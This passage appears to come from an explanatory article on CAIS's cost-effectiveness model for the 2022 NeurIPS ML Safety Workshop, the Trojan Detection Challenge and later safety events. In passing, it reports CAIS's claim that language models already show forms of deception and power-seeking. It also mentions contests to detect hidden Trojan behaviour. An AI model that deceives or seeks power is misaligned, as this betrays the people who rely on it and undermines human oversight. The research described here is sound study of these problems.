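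*Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models Through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) examined whether a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases a question. Older measures compared the wording of the answers, so they treated two answers with the same meaning as inconsistent if they used different words. The paper's measure compared meanings and agreed better with human judgements of consistency. It covers only part of reliability, because a model can be consistently wrong. Raj, Majumdar and others later wrote *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which used a prompting method to improve consistency by having a model choose among several of its own answers.

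## What CAIS estimated the workshop achieved

In July 2023, CAIS published *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, which models the benefits and costs of three programmes for machine learning professionals: the workshop, the NeurIPS ML Safety Social (an informal meetup at the conference venue) and the Trojan Detection Challenge (a contest to find hidden behaviour in neural networks). CAIS estimated that the workshop produced a benefit of about 360 "quality-adjusted research years" (QARYs) at a cost of $110,000.

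CAIS estimated the workshop's expected benefit rather than measuring its actual benefit. It evaluated each programme as if the programme had not yet taken place, though it often chose its inputs based on how the events had gone.

### The unit of benefit

One QARY is a year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. CAIS uses exchange rates to convert other research into QARYs. For example, a topic has a relevance of 10 if CAIS would trade ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on that topic.

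CAIS then adds up each participant's research over the 60 years after the event:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

Here s is a weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. The other factors change over time: h(t) is the share of a full working year spent on research, r(t) the relevance of the topic, p(t) productivity compared with the person's peak, d(t) the discount on later research, and q(t) the probability that the person still works in AI. CAIS calculates the total with and without the event and counts the difference as the benefit.

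CAIS illustrates the method with an imaginary programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 average scientists, who all work at their peak and never leave the field. Without the programme, they would all spend their careers on topics irrelevant to safety. With it, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. Every factor equals 1 except relevance, which is 0.01, so each scientist produces 60 years × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs. The group produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

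### How the workshop's estimate was built up

CAIS replaced the simplifications one at a time.

| Factors included so far | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 340 | 3,100 |
| Seniority of participants | 710 | 6,500 |
| Relevance of their research | 5,200 | 47,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 360 | 3,300 |

The first row uses the example's 0.6 QARYs per person, so its 340 QARYs correspond to about 570 participants, at roughly $200 each. Participants include contenders, who submitted papers, and attendees, who came without submitting. CAIS tried to count people as attendees only if they stayed for at least one complete presentation, and it called its numbers very rough.

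In the second row, a professor counts as ten research scientists, while an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. A PhD student's weight rises to about 0.67 after graduation, because some graduates become scientists or professors. The estimate doubles in this row because CAIS assumed a large share of the participants were professors.

The third row has the largest increase. CAIS assumed that its programmes raised the average relevance of participants' later research by 0.05 to 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the example. The workshop's 5,200 QARYs correspond to a rise of about 0.07. CAIS did not expect the workshop papers to be much more relevant than what participants would have written anyway, so nearly all of the benefit comes from later research. It thought it "plausible" that the awards for x-risk analyses and the ordinary influence of a workshop had moved contenders'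 later work slightly towards safety.

The last row reduces the total by a factor of 14, mostly because CAIS discounts research by 20% for each year it lies in the future. At that rate, 60 years of steady research are worth about as much as four and a half years done today, so discounting alone reduces the total about thirteenfold.

### The workshop compared with other programmes

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
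|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

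The social's estimated cost-effectiveness is so much higher because it cost about $15 per participant. CAIS assumed that it changed people's research slightly less than the workshop did, but that difference is small compared with the thirteenfold difference in cost. A meetup is hard to scale up, however, because an organizer could not usefully spend $110,000 on a single evening event. CAIS did not conclude from these figures that it should stop running workshops and contests.

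The Trojan Detection Challenge attracted many engineers, who have a low weight in CAIS's estimate. CAIS assumed that they did not change their research afterwards. It gives Trojan research a relevance of 10, and guessed that the other contestants already spent half their time on it and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. Moving 2% of their research to Trojans raises the average only to 5.15.

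The hypothetical power aversion prize would be a similar contest about AI systems that avoid seeking power, a topic CAIS gives a relevance of 100. The estimated benefit rises from 26 to 490 QARYs, even with $15,000 less in prizes. The result therefore depends heavily on how CAIS ranks research topics.

For direct funding, CAIS imagined a scientist with ten times the average ability who moves from an irrelevant topic to Trojans. One year of that work would be worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, which small adjustments for timing and productivity reduce to 84. CAIS gave the PhD student the same ability but a low weight, and the student is still far from peak productivity.

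This comparison favours the workshop because CAIS assumed that the benefits of direct funding end when the funding does, while the workshop's benefits last for the rest of a career. A PhD student who has spent five years on Trojans will probably keep working on something similar. If the student never left the topic, the same weights would give up to about 100 QARYs instead of 8.7, or about 400 per $1 million. The workshop would still be ahead, by a factor of about 8 rather than 94.

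### What the prize money bought

Prizes made up $100,000 of the workshop's $110,000 cost. The "cheaper workshop" is the same event with $75,000 less in prizes, which CAIS estimated would still produce 250 QARYs. The extra $75,000 therefore added 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. By CAIS's figures, that is still better than funding a scientist, but it is only about a fifth of what the first $35,000 produced per dollar.

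The returns fall because prize money affects the estimate only through the number of people who enter. A bigger prize attracts more entrants, but each new entrant lowers the average winnings of the others. With 100 entrants, for example, a $100,000 pool averages $1,000 per entrant. CAIS solves for the number of entrants at which these two effects balance.

CAIS calibrated this relationship "very informally", using survey answers for the actual budget and intuition for other budgets, so the figure of 110 is less reliable than the total. The direction is plausible, though, because authors with a finished draft had good reasons to submit it anyway.

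The calculation is less useful for judging the unusual half of the prize money, which was for x-risk analyses. CAIS entered all the awards as a single cost, and in the model a larger pool doesn't change how much each entrant's later research shifts. The model therefore can't be used to compare the effect of a dollar for x-risk analyses with that of a dollar for best papers, which would have been the most useful thing to know before anyone offered such prizes again.

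### How reliable the estimate is

Nobody measured the most important input, the shift in research topics. CAIS asked people with experience of the programmes what participants had been working on and how the event might have changed that, then adjusted the answers for consistency. CAIS concedes in a footnote that this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

A professor counts as ten scientists, so one professor who moved permanently from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of 10 would add 10 × 10 × 60 = 6,000 QARYs before discounting, more than the 5,200 CAIS estimated for the entire workshop. It seems quite possible that one of the roughly 570 participants made such a move, and also quite possible that none did.

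CAIS recommended that future evaluations compare participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group. This would be better than guessing, but if an event led only one researcher to switch to safety research, that would be very hard to distinguish from the ordinary changes of topic among several hundred researchers. The comparison could rule out a large effect more easily than confirm a small one. It is unclear whether CAIS ever made it for the workshop.

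The value of each topic is just as uncertain. CAIS acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The workshop's lead over funding a scientist is a factor of 19, so it would disappear if the true shift were a twentieth of what CAIS guessed. Other inputs matter less. When CAIS varied wages, participants' seniority and the number of authors per paper, the workshop's result stayed "somewhat stable" on a logarithmic scale, although sizeable changes can look small on that scale.

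The discount rate is also open to dispute. CAIS argued that early work counts for more because research areas tend to grow exponentially at first, and one more person makes a bigger difference in a field of 3 than in a field of 300. It considered a rate as high as 30% a year plausible, which would lower the workshop's total by roughly a third. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models, so later work should count for more. CAIS replied that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking that researchers could study, and that benchmarks would stay useful even if the design of AI systems changed. The rate hardly affects the ranking of the workshop, the social and the contest, since all three aim to change research straight away.

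CAIS was also judging its own programme, and Hendrycks gave the modellers "high-level guidance". CAIS consulted outsiders, but its staff adjusted the inputs where the two groups disagreed. This is a reason for caution about the comparison with direct funding, in which several assumptions favour CAIS's own kind of work. But CAIS published results that made its $110,000 workshop look worse than a $5,200 meetup, which an organisation interested only in promotion would probably have left out.

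CAIS opens the document by calling its assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and says most came second-hand after "a short moment of thought". It also warns that the model could miss thresholds, diffuse effects and interactions between programmes. Leaving out diffuse effects is a serious omission for this workshop, because the organisers hoped the x-risk analyses would change the field's habits. If colleagues who never attended copied the practice, the estimate is too low. The estimate could also be too high. The lowest relevance in CAIS's examples is zero, so they leave out research that makes AI more dangerous by advancing general capabilities, a risk that authors are asked to consider in the x-risk sheet.

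CAIS said it published the numbers anyway mainly to set out its assumptions for debate, and in the hope that people who disagreed would propose their own models. It meant the results to "support — not determine" decisions.

One of the readers who took up the invitation asked where the estimates of changed research came from, and after an explanation still had little sense of why the people CAIS consulted believed what they did. The reader thought the exercise mostly passed on those people's intuitions. CAIS's side answered that the ranking didn't depend much on the assumed shifts, because they differed between programmes by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. If the shifts really are that similar, this is a fair defence of the ranking of the three programmes, but it doesn't support the absolute figures.

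Another reader reran the published code and calculated that the workshop produced about 0.6 QARYs per participant and the social about 0.5. The reader was surprised that a single social event could do so much, and also noticed that the calculation for the social assumed 400 attendees in one step but implied about 312 in another, and asked whether one figure was wrong. The discrepancy would matter little compared with the uncertainty about relevance, but the reader could find it only because CAIS had released the code, which is an advantage of explicit models.

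### What came after the workshop

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does not seem to have repeated the workshop. Its web page *CAIS Field Building* lists the 2022 workshop and that year's Trojan Detection Challenge as past projects, and includes no later edition of the workshop. The active projects include a textbook, an online course and free access to a computing cluster for safety researchers.

CAIS did continue to offer prizes. SafeBench, a competition for new ways of measuring AI safety, had $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, to be split into three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. It opened in March 2024 and closed in February 2025, according to CAIS's *$250K in Prizes: SafeBench Competition Announcement*. Entrants had eleven months, enough to start a new project, compared with nine weeks for the workshop. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly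 one hundred submissions and eight winners. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily people could evaluate the measurements.

SafeBench paid for a specific kind of research, which fits the model's lesson that a prize should focus on the most relevant topics. CAIS had already offered between $100,000 and $500,000 for benchmark proposals in an earlier competition, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, which had a deadline in August 2023. The money came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. CAIS had therefore almost certainly planned to reward benchmarks before the workshop took place, rather than because of it. It is unclear what came of the earlier competition.

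The closest later event is a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), which CAIS held with the research organisation FAR.AI on 17 May 2026. Like the 2022 workshop, it took place alongside a large academic conference, the IEEE's symposium on computer security and privacy. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could check claims about an AI system without full access to it. One problem was how to prove that a company is running the same model that outside evaluators tested.

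The format was quite different. The event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), describes a closed-door meeting with invited talks, group discussions and a session for posters and demonstrations. Nicholas Carlini, who helped organise the 2022 workshop, was one of the speakers. Afterwards the organisers offered quick grants for research on the same subjects. Grants pay for future research, and in CAIS's model nearly all of the 2022 workshop's value came from later research. However, neither account connects the choice of grants to the model, and a narrower subject may simply have suited a smaller meeting.

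Other organisations also brought safety researchers together around the big conferences. FAR.AI's *News* page lists alignment workshops in New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego, London and Seoul between 2023 and 2026. The San Diego workshop took place just before NeurIPS 2025 and drew over 300 people. FAR.AI ran these events itself, outside the conferences' official programmes. A count of official workshops focused on existential risk at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2022 would better indicate whether mainstream machine learning took up the subject, but it is unclear how many there have been.

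One visitor's blog post, *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025), estimates that about half a dozen posters at the main conference, or 0.1% of the total, were specifically about safety. The estimate seems to be based on the conference's own categories, so it probably leaves out papers on robustness or interpretability. Still, it suggests that safety was far from a major theme of the main programme three years after the workshop.

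Even a large increase would be hard to credit to the workshop. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the event, and interest in AI and its dangers grew enormously over the following months. In 2023 CAIS published a statement on AI risk, signed by hundreds of experts and public figures, that newspapers around the world covered. Any of the 570 or so participants who moved into safety research after December 2022 had plenty of other reasons for doing it.
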